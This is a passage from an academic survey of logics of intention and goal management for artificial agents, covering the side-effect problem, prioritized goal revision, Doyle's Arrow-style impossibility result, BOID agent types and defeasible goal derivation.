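| Realism | BEL(φ) → GOAL(φ) | G ⊆ B | Being sure the sun will rise without having that as a goal | Strong and weak realism |
| Strong realism | GOAL(α) → BEL(α) | Every b in B has some g ⊑ b in G | Having the goal of delivering a parcel while unsure whether any route is open | Realism and weak realism |
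| Weak realism | BEL(φ) → ¬GOAL(¬φ) | B ∩ G ≠ ∅ | Believing that an option is open and having the goal of closing it | Strong realism |

Suppose a robot has to take a lift to deliver a parcel and thinks the lift may be broken. B then contains one tree with a route to delivery and one without. Under realism, the robot can choose the tree with the route. Under strong realism, G must also contain some part of the other tree, and no part of that tree includes a delivery. The robot therefore cannot have the delivery as a goal until it is sure it could succeed. This is a serious drawback, because people often pursue goals they are not sure they can reach.

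Weak realism allows the robot to try, but it causes a different problem when applied to trees unchanged. Someone may believe they could smoke and have the goal of making sure they never do. Under strong realism, they form this goal by cutting the branches on which they smoke. Weak realism requires G to include at least one tree from B with all its branches, so smoking remains an option in that tree. The problem does not arise on timelines, which have no branches to cut.

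Under all three conditions, an agent cannot have the goal of catching a train that it believes it will miss whatever it does.

### Intending a filling without intending the pain

A patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that the filling will hurt. It would be odd to conclude that the patient intends to be in pain. A theory has a side-effect problem if its axioms lead to such conclusions.

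Let f stand for "the tooth is filled" and p for "the patient is in pain". Suppose the patient is not in pain now, and B contains two timelines, one in which the patient has a filling and feels pain, and one in which neither happens. The patient wants the filling, so under realism G can contain only the first timeline. That timeline also includes the pain, so the pain is a goal too. In terms of axioms, realism turns the belief that f leads to p into a goal, and closure under implication then derives the goal p from the goal f.

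Cohen and Levesque try to avoid the conclusion that the patient also intends the pain. If the patient later learns about an anaesthetic, B will include a timeline with a painless filling, so the patient can drop the pain as a goal and keep the filling. If the patient drops the pain without believing that it has happened or never will, it was not a persistent goal, and so the patient never intended it.

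Rao and Georgeff object that this works only if the patient stops believing that the filling will hurt. If the patient believes it until the filling is done, and feels no pain before then, the two goals last equally long. The patient also expects both the filling and the pain to follow its own action. The pain then satisfies every part of the definition, so by that definition the patient intends it.

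This solution also makes today's intentions depend on later events. Two patients could have the same beliefs and goals today, yet only one would intend the pain, because the other will hear about the anaesthetic next week.

Rao and Georgeff's solution does not depend on the future. In their version, B contains a tree in which every filling hurts. G contains part of this tree, as strong realism requires, and another tree in which the filling is painless. Both trees in G include the filling, but only one includes the pain, so the filling is a goal and the pain is not. A similar additional tree in I keeps the pain from being an intention. The patient still believes that the filling will hurt and can therefore decide to bring a painkiller.

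The additional, painless tree is hard to interpret, however. Rao and Georgeff explain a tree in G as what the agent would want if a particular tree in B were the real world. The painless tree does not come from any tree in B, and the patient believes it is impossible. The axioms also permit such trees but do not require them. If G contains only parts of trees from B, the pain is a goal again, because none of those parts contains the filling without the pain. The logic therefore allows both a patient who intends the pain and one who does not.

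It also fails to distinguish side effects from necessary means. Bratman held that an agent who intends an end should intend whatever it believes to be a necessary means to it, and Singh's chapter contrasts this with side effects. The patient ought to intend to sit in the dentist's chair, but need not intend the pain. Yet in every world the patient considers possible, both accompany the filling. The additional trees that allow the patient not to intend the pain can also allow the patient not to intend to sit in the chair. To treat the two differently, a theory needs to represent which one helps bring about the filling.

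In *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* (1991), Rao and Georgeff compare Cohen and Levesque's logic with their own earlier one, using another of Bratman's principles, the asymmetry thesis. It holds that it is irrational to intend something while believing that one will not do it, but it can be rational to intend it without believing that one will. They conclude that Cohen and Levesque's logic captures some aspects of the thesis but does not solve every side-effect problem, while theirs solves all of these problems but captures only a weak form of the thesis. They then combine ideas from both logics.

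### Konolige and Pollack: intentions as separate items

In their 1993 paper *A Representationalist Theory of Intention*, Kurt Konolige and Martha Pollack argued that the usual possible-worlds logics are unsuited to modeling intentions. They still used possible worlds to describe what an intention is about, but stored each intention as a separate item.

Let F be the set of worlds in which the tooth is filled, and P the set of worlds in which the patient is in pain. The patient intends the filling if F is among the stored items, and intends the pain only if P is also among them. Even if every world in B that belongs to F also belongs to P, the patient does not have to store P. An intention to deliver a parcel also no longer implies an intention to either deliver or burn it, because the two correspond to different sets of worlds.

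The stored intentions must still be jointly achievable, meaning that at least one world in B belongs to every stored set. This is Bratman's strong consistency. No world that the patient considers possible includes both a filling and no pain, so the patient cannot intend both to get a filling and to avoid pain altogether. An unintended side effect can therefore rule out other intentions.

Konolige and Pollack also recorded which intentions serve as means to others. The intention to sit in the chair can be linked to the intention to get the filling, but the pain has no such link because the agent does not intend it. This lets the model treat means and side effects differently, but the agent's planner has to supply the links.

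The main objection to this approach is that it also blocks inferences that seem correct. For example, it does not allow the inference that a patient who intends "a filling and a check-up" as one item intends the filling. Meyer and colleagues describe the same drawback in a logic by Su and others, which avoids side effects by replacing the usual set of preferred worlds with a more flexible structure. In that logic, preferring two things together does not imply preferring each. A designer who wants such inferences has to add them as separate rules. The approach still cannot distinguish logically equivalent intentions.

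Later theorists continued to represent intentions explicitly for other reasons. Hunsberger and Ortiz (2008), in *Dynamic Intention Structures I*, wanted to represent incomplete intentions, such as a group's intention to hire a van before its members have agreed on which van to hire or who will drive it.

Whether closure under consequence is a fault depends partly on the purpose of the theory. People may not notice what their intentions entail, or may notice it and still not want it. In Singh's example, someone intends to have an operation but does not intend to spend a day in hospital, even if the operation entails it. But he thinks a designer may reasonably require an artificial agent to have worked out its priorities and to be responsible for whatever it does. He adds that theories without closure can easily become too complicated to use, but still regards closure as a shortcoming in a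 theory meant to clarify what intentions are.

### Coherent goals and permitted goals

A coherent goal can still be terrible. Singh repeats Bratman's example of a bomber who intends to destroy a munitions factory and believes the explosion will also destroy the school next door. Rao and Georgeff's axioms allow him to intend to destroy the factory without intending to destroy the school. They would also allow a bomber to have destroying the school as his goal, as long as he believed he could do it.

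General axioms about belief, goal and intention treat all propositions alike, so they cannot permit a hospital robot's goal of delivering a parcel while forbidding the goal of crossing a closed ward. Take any state the axioms allow in which the robot has the first goal but not the second. Swapping "the parcel arrives" and "the robot crosses the ward" throughout the model produces a state in which the robot has the second goal but not the first, and the axioms allow that state too. A designer who wants to forbid the second goal needs an additional axiom that mentions the ward, such as "the robot never has the goal of crossing the ward".

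The effect of such a ban depends on how the logic treats side effects. Suppose the robot believes that the staff are going to wheel it across the ward, whatever it does. Under realism, the crossing becomes one of its goals, so the ban leaves it with no admissible state. Under Rao and Georgeff's axioms, the robot can believe that it will cross the ward without having the crossing as a goal. But this also creates a loophole. If the only delivery route runs through the ward, the robot can have the delivery as a goal, believe that it will have to cross the ward, and still comply with the ban. The designer could close the loophole by requiring the robot to intend the necessary means to its goals, or by restricting its actions directly.

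The axioms also do not determine which goals an agent should choose. Rao and Georgeff require goals to be consistent, but they leave to other work how an agent forms intentions through deliberation. If a patient wants both to get a filling and to avoid all pain, their logic allows either desire to become a goal and provides no basis for choosing between them.

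## What an agent does with goals that cannot all be achieved

A patient who wants a filling and no pain needs a way to choose between the two goals. The patient can then drop the goal not chosen, or keep it in case the dentist offers an anaesthetic.

### How goals come into conflict

Some goals contradict each other, such as having a cupboard locked at noon and having it unlocked at noon. If the goals don't specify times, they may be compatible, since a robot can lock the cupboard in the morning and unlock it in the afternoon. Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, point out that most agent programming languages cannot express goals about how things develop over time. Language designers therefore often let an agent store contradictory goals, so that it can bring about opposite states at different times.

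Some goals conflict because they need the same limited resource. A robot with 10 units of charge can do any two of three tasks that use 4 units each, but not all three. Checking the tasks in pairs would miss this conflict, so a program has to add up the charge needed for the whole set.

A plan for one goal can also undo what a plan for another has achieved. Tate (1975), in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, used a block-stacking task to illustrate interactions that the problem-solving programs of the time could not handle. In a simple case, a robot arm that moves one block at a time has to put block A on block B and block B on block C. If it starts by putting A on B, it has to take A off again before it can move B. It can achieve both goals without this extra work by putting B on C first. Tate suggested that a program could use the interactions it discovers to guide its search for a solution.

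Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Meyer (2009) argued in *Goals in Conflict* that logically consistent goals can still conflict, for example when an agent has chosen several of them as ways to reach the same higher goal. A traveller could reserve both a cab and a seat on the airport bus, but needs only one.

Whether goals are consistent can also depend on the circumstances. *Properties of Goal Systems* (Rosencrantz, 2008) therefore treats consistency as relative to the decision situation. If the robot gets access to a charger, it can do all three tasks, although the tasks have not changed. No similar change in circumstances would resolve the conflict over the cupboard at noon.

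### Choosing tasks for a limited battery

Suppose the robot again has 10 units of charge and cannot recharge until tomorrow. Task A uses 9 units and is worth 5 points. Tasks B and C use 5 units each and are worth 3 points each. The robot can do a set of tasks today if together they need at most 10 units. The table shows the results of six ways to respond.

| Response | Result | Total value |
|---|---|---|
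| Forbid sets that exceed the battery | ∅, {A}, {B}, {C} or {B, C} | 0, 5, 3, 3 or 6 |
| Take a maximal consistent subset | {A} or {B, C} | 5 or 6 |
| Keep only what all maximal subsets share | ∅ | 0 |
| Follow a priority order with A first | {A} | 5 |
| Maximise total value | {B, C} | 6 |
| Store all three but block inferences that combine them | A, B and C stored, none chosen yet | – |

If the robot is only forbidden to adopt sets of tasks that exceed its battery, it can comply by doing nothing. Requiring a maximal consistent subset rules that out, because the robot must then add tasks until no other task fits. {B} is not maximal, since C still fits. But the robot might sensibly prefer to do only B and save 5 units for an emergency. In 1990, Doyle similarly let an agent choose among all consistent subsets of its beliefs, not just the maximal ones, because some beliefs take more effort to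 work out, or do more harm, than they are worth.

An agent should also take maximal subsets from its list of goals, not from everything those goals entail. Suppose a robot has the goal of delivering a parcel. If its goals are closed under logical consequence, it also has the goals "deliver the parcel or paint the corridor" and "deliver the parcel or leave the corridor unpainted". If the hospital tells it not to deliver the parcel, it has to give up the delivery goal. It cannot keep both of the other goals, because together they entail the delivery, but a maximal subset always includes one of them. Since the robot may not deliver the parcel, keeping the first commits it to painting the corridor and keeping the second commits it to leaving the corridor unpainted, although nobody had expressed a view on painting. Doyle describes the same problem for beliefs and credits Bernhard Nebel with a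 solution, choosing from a finite list of basic propositions.

A more cautious agent keeps only the goals that belong to every maximal subset, which are the goals that are not part of any conflict. If the robot also had to send a message that used no charge, the message would be in every maximal subset, and the robot could safely send it first. But this method does not help the robot choose between conflicting goals. The robot rejects all of A, B and C, and also all three 4-unit tasks, even though it could do any two of those tasks.

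Keeping only the beliefs that all the maximal subsets share amounts to suspending judgement. Doyle argued that even this can be irrational. He cited the story of a man who will be killed unless he chooses one of two doors, one hiding a beautiful woman and the other a tiger. If the man refuses to judge which door is which, he is certain to die.

An agent with a priority order goes through its goals from most to least important and adds each one that is consistent with those it has already chosen. The result is always a maximal consistent subset. Any maximal consistent subset can be produced by an order that lists its members first, so the choice depends entirely on the order. If A comes first, the robot scores 5 points when it could have scored 6.

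Doyle gave a more extreme example, with 1,001 propositions of nearly equal value. If the highest-ranked proposition is incompatible with each of the others, an agent that follows a strict ranking keeps it and discards the other 1,000. He thought it more reasonable to settle the conflict by a vote among the propositions or by weighing them against each other.

Maximising total value avoids this result but needs more information. The designer has to measure all goals on one scale, and the value of a set of goals has to equal the sum of their separate values. If B and C both bring the same medicine to the same patient, doing both may be worth little more than doing one. Choosing the most valuable set within a budget is the knapsack problem, for which no known method is fast in every case. Following a priority order takes only one check per goal. The two methods always agree if each goal is worth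 more than all lower-ranked goals combined, for example if A, B and C were worth 7, 4 and 2 points.

### Goals that become inactive and return

In Khan and Lespérance's theory, agents follow a priority order among their goals but keep the goals they pass over. The theory uses the situation calculus, a logical language in which actions lead from one situation to the next. A path is an infinite sequence of situations that the agent could bring about through its actions. A goal is a condition on paths, so it can require something to happen eventually or to remain true forever.

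Each priority level has one goal, and level 0 is the most important. Let Gₙ be the set of paths that satisfy the goal at level n, and let K be the set of paths that are possible as far as the agent knows. The agent starts with K and narrows it down level by level. In simplified notation, with C₋₁ = K:

- Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ ∩ Gₙ, if this intersection is not empty
- Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ otherwise.

The goal at level n is active in the first case and inactive in the second. The agent's chosen goals, which correspond to intentions, are the conditions that hold on all the paths that remain after all levels.

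In Khan and Lespérance's example, an agent wants, in order of priority, always to be rich (level 0), eventually to get a PhD (level 1) and always to be happy (level 2). It knows that the PhD is incompatible with both being rich and being happy. It therefore chooses to be rich, skips the PhD and adds being happy. Then it goes bankrupt, so it can no longer always be rich. The agent now chooses the PhD, and being happy becomes inactive. If it had deleted the PhD at the start, it would have been left with only its least important goal, being happy.

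The battery example works the same way. With the order A, B, C, the robot chooses A and leaves B and C inactive. If the person waiting for A goes home before the robot sets off, A becomes impossible and the robot chooses B and C, whereas it would have nothing left to do if it had deleted them.

When the agent adopts a goal, it assigns the goal a level in its list, and the goals at that level and below each move down by one. The new goal becomes active if it is compatible with the chosen goals above it, even if it displaces chosen goals below. When the agent drops a goal, it also clears every level whose goal entails the dropped one.

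This rule also handles subgoals, which Khan and Lespérance's *Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change* stores together with their parent goals. In the paper's example, an agent that wants to be rich adopts working hard as a means to being rich, and being energetic as a means to working hard. This adds two entries, "be rich and work hard" and "be rich, work hard and be energetic". If the agent drops the goal of working hard, both entries disappear, but the goal of being rich stays. If it goes bankrupt instead, both entries become inactive, since neither is possible without being rich.

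Khan and Lespérance prove that the chosen goals never contradict one another and never include anything the agent knows to be impossible. As in Cohen and Levesque's theory, they do include whatever the agent knows to be inevitable. To separate these inevitable outcomes from goals the agent is motivated to pursue, Khan and Lespérance define primary chosen goals, which follow from a single active level. A patient can have the filling as a primary goal without having the pain as one, because the knowledge that fillings hurt is part of K and not of the goal. But any logical consequence of a primary goal is also a primary goal, so the robot that intends to deliver a parcel is still committed to "deliver the parcel or burn it".

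Combining two wishes in one level is risky because the agent treats each level as a whole. If level 0 contains "do A and do B" and the agent cannot do both, it skips the level and stops considering A and B, even though it could have done either one.

A larger drawback is that the agents are not very committed to their intentions. When the agent in the example went bankrupt, it gave up the goal of being happy, although it had chosen that goal and could still achieve it. Khan and Lespérance compare this to Bratman's filter override, which normally lets only certain important options through the filter. In their theory, any compatible goal of higher priority gets through. They accept that an agent may waste effort by recalculating its best set of goals at every step, and regard the theory as describing an ideal rationality against which more limited agents can be measured. Their claim that the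 agent maximises its utility is true only if utility means following the priority order, because with A first the robot still scores 5 points and not 6.

The theory also requires a complete ranking without ties. Khan and Lespérance criticise an earlier theory by Shapiro and Brewka, which allows goals to share a level. An agent in that theory can resolve a tie one way before an action and another way after it, even if the action has nothing to do with either goal. A complete ranking without ties prevents such switches, but the designer then has to rank B and C even if there is no reason to prefer one.

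Rules for revising goals can also favour priority over total value. Khan and Lespérance discuss several such rules by da Costa Pereira and colleagues. One requires the agent always to intend the most preferred achievable set of desires. Another requires it to adopt a new desire and give up any conflicting intentions if it likes the desire at least as much as each of those intentions. Suppose the robot already intends to do B and C when A comes up. A is worth more than either B or C, so the second rule makes the robot switch to A. But if it ranks sets by total value, the first rule makes it keep B and C, which together are worth more than A. A designer who accepts both rules therefore cannot rank sets by adding up points. Khan and Lespérance consider the rules sound for their own agents, which have a complete ranking, though they prove only some of the rules.

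An agent's goals can also conflict with what another person wants. *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus* (De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2020) extends the theory to this case with a model that psychiatrists developed for family therapy. The model sorts options into four groups according to who proposes them: both people, only the agent, only the other person, or neither. The agent can accept or reject each group, which gives 2⁴ = 16 ways to respond. In the paper's example, one character wants to play cards or watch a film, and the other suggests a film or tea in the garden. If the first character accepts only shared options, he chooses the film. If he adopts the other's view, he accepts the film or the tea. If he rejects everything either of them proposed, he goes out. The model describes how people respond to each other without recommending any response.

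### Storing conflicting goals without combining them

In Khan and Lespérance's model, an agent can store incompatible goals safely because each level has its own set of paths. A program that stores all its goals as formulas in one list needs some other protection, because in classical logic a contradiction entails every statement. If a robot has "the cupboard is locked" and "the cupboard is not locked" as goals and draws every conclusion from them, it also has the goal of crossing the closed ward.

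One remedy counts φ as an agent's goal if some consistent subset of its list entails φ. The robot then has each of the two goals about the cupboard, but the two together yield no further goals. In the battery example, it has A, B and C as goals, and also "B and C", but not "A and B". A stricter version derives goals only from single items on the list, which also excludes "B and C".

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues developed two semantics for conflicting goals, one based on propositional logic and the other on default logic. If the designer turned each of the robot's tasks into a default rule of the form "do this task if it is consistent to do so", the robot would have two possible solutions, {A} and {B, C}, which are also the maximal consistent subsets of its tasks.

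Khan and Lespérance note that van Riemsdijk and colleagues do not address how an agent chooses which goals to pursue actively. Blocking bad inferences keeps the robot's list of goals usable, but the robot still needs a way to decide between A and the other two tasks, such as a priority order or a measure of value.

### Detecting interference while the agent runs

Many programs do not check for conflicts. Winikoff, in *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions*, calls agent platforms "surprisingly naive" in how they handle interactions between goals. Khan and Lespérance, in *Logical Foundations for a Rational BDI Agent Programming Language*, explain that, for efficiency, agent programming languages ignore an agent's other intentions when selecting a plan, so the plan may be incompatible with them. Their 2010 paper gives the example of CAN-PLAN, a language in which an agent can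 search for a complete way to carry out a plan before starting it. The agent searches separately for each plan, so two successful searches may produce plans that clash.

*Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff, 2003) describes agents that look for clashes between their goals while they are running. For each goal, the agent keeps a summary of what the plans for achieving it require and what they change. The summary distinguishes definite effects, which occur whichever plan the agent uses, from potential effects, which occur only with some of the plans. The agent uses these summaries to schedule its steps so that no step undoes a condition that another goal still needs.

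For example, a robot may unlock a cupboard to take out a medicine while also having the goal of securing the room. If it locks the cupboard before taking out the medicine, it has to start again. An agent that protects the condition "the cupboard is unlocked" until it has the medicine will postpone locking the cupboard and achieve both goals. Scheduling does not help with the three 4-unit tasks, because they require 12 units in total in any order.

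The checks can require a lot of computation, because the summaries can grow exponentially with the number of goals and plans the agent has adopted. Shaw, Farwer and Bordini (2008), in *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem*, noted that Thangarajah and colleagues had reported experiments on each type of reasoning about goals separately. Such results do not show how much computation an agent would need to run all the checks together. Shaw and Bordini had earlier proposed a method without summaries, which translates the agent's goals and plans into a Petri net, a formal model of processes that run in parallel. Checks that avoid summaries are not necessarily faster.

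### Acting on a coherent part of one's attitudes

In 1988, Doyle argued that designers cannot realistically assume that an agent's attitudes are consistent. Checking for consistency may take a great deal of computation or even be impossible, and many systems contain information from several experts who disagree. He proposed that an inconsistent agent act on a coherent subset of its attitudes, which could differ from one action to the next. He called this approach representative self-government and compared it to politics, in which a committee or an official acts for people with conflicting interests.

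The chosen part might satisfy a maximal consistent subset of the agent's preferences. Doyle pointed out that such a choice is Pareto optimal, meaning that any alternative that satisfies a further preference fails to satisfy one that the choice satisfies. If the robot simply prefers doing each task to not doing it, both {A} and {B, C} are Pareto optimal. Doyle considered Pareto optimality a very weak condition and saw no generally accepted standard for choosing among the options that meet it.

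An agent whose attitudes are incomplete may also have to add some before it can act. A robot with no view on whether A is better than B and C together could adopt one for the day. Doyle suggested that an agent might keep the attitudes it is acting on in a "self-image", separate from its full and possibly inconsistent set, and use different self-images for different decisions.

He recognised that the agent's behaviour would still be inconsistent over time. When resources are limited, switching between goals can waste them. If the robot spends 2 units on A and then switches to B, it has 3 units left once it has finished B. That is too few to finish A, which needs 7 more, or to do C, which needs 5, so it scores only 3 points. It could have scored 5 by staying with A, or 6 by doing B and C from the start. The agents in Khan and Lespérance's theory also recalculate at every step, but a fixed priority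 order would keep the robot on A unless its circumstances changed.

### The limits of a universal method

A robot may have several criteria for choosing among sets of goals. Suppose it can do any two of the 4-unit tasks X, Y and Z, and ranks the three pairs by urgency, patient comfort and staff convenience:

- urgency: XY, then XZ, then YZ
- comfort: XZ, then YZ, then XY
- convenience: YZ, then XY, then XZ.

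If the robot compares options by which ranks higher on most of its three criteria, XY beats XZ, XZ beats YZ, and YZ beats XY, each by two to one. Whichever option it chooses, another ranks higher on two of the three criteria.

Doyle showed in 1990 that the problem is not specific to voting. He considered methods that combine several rankings of possible belief states into one overall ranking. The rankings can be partial, so a criterion need not compare every pair of options. Doyle set five conditions:

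- The method works for any collection of partial rankings and uses only those rankings.
- If at least one criterion strictly prefers X to Y and none strictly prefers Y to X, the overall ranking puts X above Y.
- The overall ranking of X and Y depends only on how the criteria rank X and Y, not on other options.
- No single criterion always determines the result.
- If any criterion compares X and Y, so does the overall ranking.

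No method meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. The proof builds on the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining different people's preferences. Arrow's theorem covers complete rankings, and a method that worked for all partial rankings would also work for complete ones.

Doyle's paper is about beliefs, but the proof does not depend on what the options are, so the result also applies to rankings of goal sets. Two years earlier, Doyle had compared an agent's choice among its conflicting attitudes, including desires and intentions, to a group decision.

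Despite this result, an agent can still choose sensibly between its goals in some cases. If the battery robot only has to compare {A} with {B, C}, a majority vote works because there are only two options. Voting can also work with more options if the criteria are similar enough. For example, each criterion could favour a certain level of energy use and prefer options closer to that level. Adding up points, as in the battery example, avoids the theorem in another way, because points measure how much better one task is than another, whereas Doyle's first condition allows only rankings.

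A designer can also give up one of the conditions. Without the last condition, the agent may leave some options unranked even though its criteria compare them, which Doyle saw as another form of the scepticism he had criticised. Without the condition about other options, the robot's choice between {A} and {B, C} might change when another task became available, even if the robot did not choose that task. The designer can instead let one criterion decide and use the next only to break ties. Doyle expected such fixed orders to be inflexible and to need repeated correction by hand, but designers often use them, including for conflicts between an agent's obligations and its desires.

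## Obligations as a source of goals, and the priority rules that settle conflicts

A designer can rank whole kinds of attitude so that one kind always takes priority over another. For example, a hospital could build a robot that always puts its obligations before its desires. But an obligation does not by itself give the robot a goal, so a theory of such agents also has to explain where goals come from, a step theorists call goal generation. The agent applies conditional rules, such as "if you go to the conference, you are obliged to take a cheap room", to what it observes and produces one or more candidate sets of goals.

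### How the BOID architecture generates goals

BOID is an agent architecture named after its four components: beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Broersen, Dastani and colleagues designed it for agents that face more demands than they can meet and mainly have to decide which desires and obligations to follow (*The BOID Architecture*, 2001). It extends Richmond Thomason's logic of beliefs and desires with conditional obligations and prior intentions (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005).

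Each component contains rules of the form a → b. Under an obligation rule, the agent is obliged to have b as a goal if its set already contains a and b does not contradict that set. The intention rules record decisions the agent made earlier.

The agent has three inputs:

- a set W of observations, which no rule can override
- four sets of rules, B, O, I and D, one for each component
- a priority function ρ, which gives each rule a number.

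It then builds a set E as follows:

1. It starts with E = W.
2. It looks for rules that apply. A rule a → b applies if E contains a but neither b nor the negation of b.
3. Of these rules, it takes the one that ρ ranks first and adds b to E, along with everything that follows logically.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no rule applies.

The final E is called an extension, as in default logic. It contains the agent's observations, beliefs and goals. A planning component then looks for actions that would achieve the goals. In the 2001 paper the rule with the lowest number comes first, whereas in later papers the rule with the highest number does.

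If belief rules come first, the agent applies them again each time it adds a goal, so it works out what it expects to follow from that goal before it considers the next. A rule can add a goal only when the rule's condition is already in E. This prevents two goals from supporting each other in a circle, which Doyle's groundedness principle also excluded.

### Realistic, selfish and social agents

Conflicts can arise within any of the four components or between any combination of them, which gives fifteen kinds of conflict. An agent type settles conflicts between components by ranking the components, so that every rule in a higher component comes before every rule in a lower one. There are 24 possible rankings. Broersen and colleagues call an agent realistic if it ranks beliefs first, which leaves six. A realistic agent is selfish if it ranks desires above obligations, and social if it does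 the reverse.

*A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) describes an agent that is obliged to settle a debt, intends to attend a conference and desires a holiday, but believes it can afford only one of the three. The table shows what each realistic type of agent would do. The letters give the order of priority.

| Order | Type | First choice | If that becomes impossible |
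|---|---|---|---|
| BIOD | Social | Conference | Debt |
| BOID | Social | Debt | Conference |
| BODI | Social | Debt | Holiday |
| BIDO | Selfish | Conference | Holiday |
| BDIO | Selfish | Holiday | Conference |
| BDOI | Selfish | Holiday | Debt |

Broersen and colleagues count a BIOD agent, whose intentions override its obligations, as social even though it leaves its debt unpaid to attend a conference. They reason that intentions are meant to keep an agent's behaviour stable, and that a social agent may break an obligation if it had already planned something else. They call an agent stable if its intentions override both its obligations and its desires. Dastani and van der Torre require only that intentions override desires, so they also count BOID agents, whose obligations override their intentions, as stable.

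### Booking a conference hotel

Suppose an agent has four rules and no observations:

- intention: go to the conference
- belief: if you go, no room is both cheap and close to the venue
- obligation: if you go, take a cheap room
- desire: if you go, stay close to the venue.

At first, only the intention rule applies, so the agent adds going to the conference. The belief rule now applies, and the agent adds that no room is both cheap and close. A social agent applies its obligation rule next and adds taking a cheap room. The room therefore will not be close, so the desire rule no longer applies. The social agent's final goals are to go to the conference and take a cheap room.

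A selfish agent applies the desire rule before the obligation rule. It chooses the close room, infers that this room will not be cheap, and so never applies the obligation rule. Where intentions come in the order makes no difference here, because no other rule applies until the agent has decided to go.

Broersen and colleagues give a similar example. An agent is obliged to limit its spending by choosing either a cheap flight and a better hotel or an expensive flight and a budget hotel. It desires the better hotel, but knows that a secretary has already booked the expensive flight. A social agent would take the budget hotel, and a selfish one would take the better hotel and overspend.

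If beliefs came last in the first example, the agent would add the conference, the cheap room and the close room before it reached the belief rule. By then its set would contradict the belief, so the rule would not apply. The agent would then try to book a room that is both cheap and close, despite having a belief rule that no such room exists. Ranking beliefs between obligations and desires would avoid the mistake in this example, but an agent with that ranking would still adopt the goal of taking a cheap room if it believed there were none. The realistic types rule out both errors by applying the belief rule first.

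### When several goal sets are possible

If ρ gives every rule a different number, the agent gets a single extension. If two rules that apply are tied, it tries each separately and may end up with several extensions. In an example from Dastani and van der Torre, an agent believes it is in a non-smoking area. It intends to smoke, but also intends not to smoke in non-smoking areas. If the second intention ranks higher, the agent does not smoke in the only extension. If they are tied, there is also an extension in which it does, and the agent needs a further component to choose between the two.

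Broersen and colleagues argue that an agent should complete each candidate set before choosing. In their example, taken from earlier work by Dignum and others, Al has promised to do one task for Bob and another for Chris, and cannot do both. If he decides against Bob's task, he must tell Bob. If Al compares only the two tasks, he overlooks this duty, because it arises only once he has decided against Bob's task. Yet the duty may matter more than the task, since Bob would consider Al unreliable if he heard nothing. BOID builds one set in which Al does Bob's task and another in which he does Chris's task and tells Bob, so Al can compare the two sets with all their consequences.

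### Keeping obligations, norms and desires apart from goals

In BOID, an obligation rule can add a goal directly. In Dignum and colleagues' architecture, obligations, norms and desires only rank possible outcomes. A separate process combines these rankings to decide which goals to adopt or drop, and another then decides which of the goals the agent should commit to as intentions.

Dignum and colleagues use "norm" in a narrower sense than usual. For them, a norm belongs to a group and is fairly stable, while an obligation is owed to a particular individual and usually results from something the agent did, such as placing an order. The three sources rank outcomes in different ways:

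- Desires put one outcome above another if it satisfies every desire that the other does and at least one more.
- Norms rank outcomes by their benefit to the group.
- Obligations rank outcomes by the penalties the agent would face.

Agent a is obliged to agent b to bring about p in situation q if outcomes with p and q rank above outcomes with q but not p, and the best outcomes with q all include p. Obligations from the same source must be consistent, so Al cannot be obliged to Bob both to do a task and not to do it. But he can be obliged to Bob to do the task and to Chris not to do it.

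In the full version of Dignum and colleagues' Amazon example, the software agent needs one copy of a book and has a budget of $50. It has committed to pay $40 to Amazon, $35 to an eBay seller, and $28 to a broker called El Cheapo. Cancelling the Amazon order costs $10. Not paying the eBay seller would damage the buyer's public reputation, while backing out with El Cheapo would cause only minor trouble. The penalties therefore favour paying Amazon, but the norms favour paying the eBay seller, because public commitments take priority. The desire to spend as little as possible favours El Cheapo, since $28 plus the cancellation fee is $38, still less than Amazon's $40.

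The impossibility result that Doyle applied to combining rankings also holds here. One way around it is to let a single source decide. Dignum and colleagues call an agent dutiful if obligations prevail, social if norms prevail and hedonistic if desires prevail. The dutiful agent would pay Amazon, the social agent eBay and the hedonistic agent El Cheapo. The designer could instead put all three rankings on one scale and give each a weight, but Dignum and colleagues object that fixed weights ignore the agent's situation. For example, a gain of $10 matters less to someone with a higher income.

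Alternatively, Dignum and colleagues suggest choosing the option that ranks first under at least two of the three sources (desires, obligations and norms). If obligations and norms agree, an agent that follows its desires instead may face sanctions that make its later goals harder to achieve. If desires and obligations agree, they override the norms, which Dignum and colleagues justify on the grounds that the agent chose to take on those obligations. However, the rule is meant for choices between two options, and it doesn't settle the bookseller case because a different seller ranks first under each source.

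The agent in the story instead persuades Amazon to waive the fee, then discovers that the eBay listing misdescribed the book, which lets it cancel that purchase. It can then buy from El Cheapo without breaking any obligation. No method of combining the original rankings would have produced this solution, because the agent removed the conflict by changing its obligations.

### Deriving goals and intentions from a list of acceptable outcomes

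BOID has separate rules for desires and intentions. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, derive both from a single kind of rule, which lists acceptable outcomes from best to worst. Their example is Alice's plan for Saturday:

saturday ⇒ visit John ⊙ visit parents ⊙ watch a film

The symbol ⊙ means "or, failing that". If John is away, Alice visits her parents, and if she cannot do that either, she watches a film at home. Four attitudes come from such a list:

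- A desire is any outcome on the list, unless a stronger rule supports its opposite.
- A goal is the most preferred outcome that remains a desire.
- An intention is the most preferred outcome that the agent's beliefs do not rule out.
- A social intention is the most preferred outcome that neither the agent's beliefs nor its obligations rule out.

A goal in this sense may be impossible to achieve. If Alice knows that John is away, visiting him is still her goal, but she intends to visit her parents. If John is at home but under house arrest and the law forbids visitors, she can intend to visit him, while her social intention is to visit her parents.

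Obligations can form lists too. For example, a driver must not cause damage, must pay compensation if they do, and faces foreclosure if they don't pay. The agent moves down this list when it breaks an obligation, but moves down a list of outcomes when it has to rule one out.

The underlying system is a defeasible logic, in which a rule supports its conclusion unless a contrary rule or fact defeats it. A theory in this logic consists of facts, rules for beliefs, obligations and outcomes, and a relation that makes some rules stronger than others. An agent has q as an intention if this is given as a fact, or if

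1. no fact contradicts q or the intention to achieve it
2. some rule whose conditions hold supports q, and the agent believes that every outcome listed before q is false
3. every rule for the opposite of q either does not apply or loses to a stronger rule for q.

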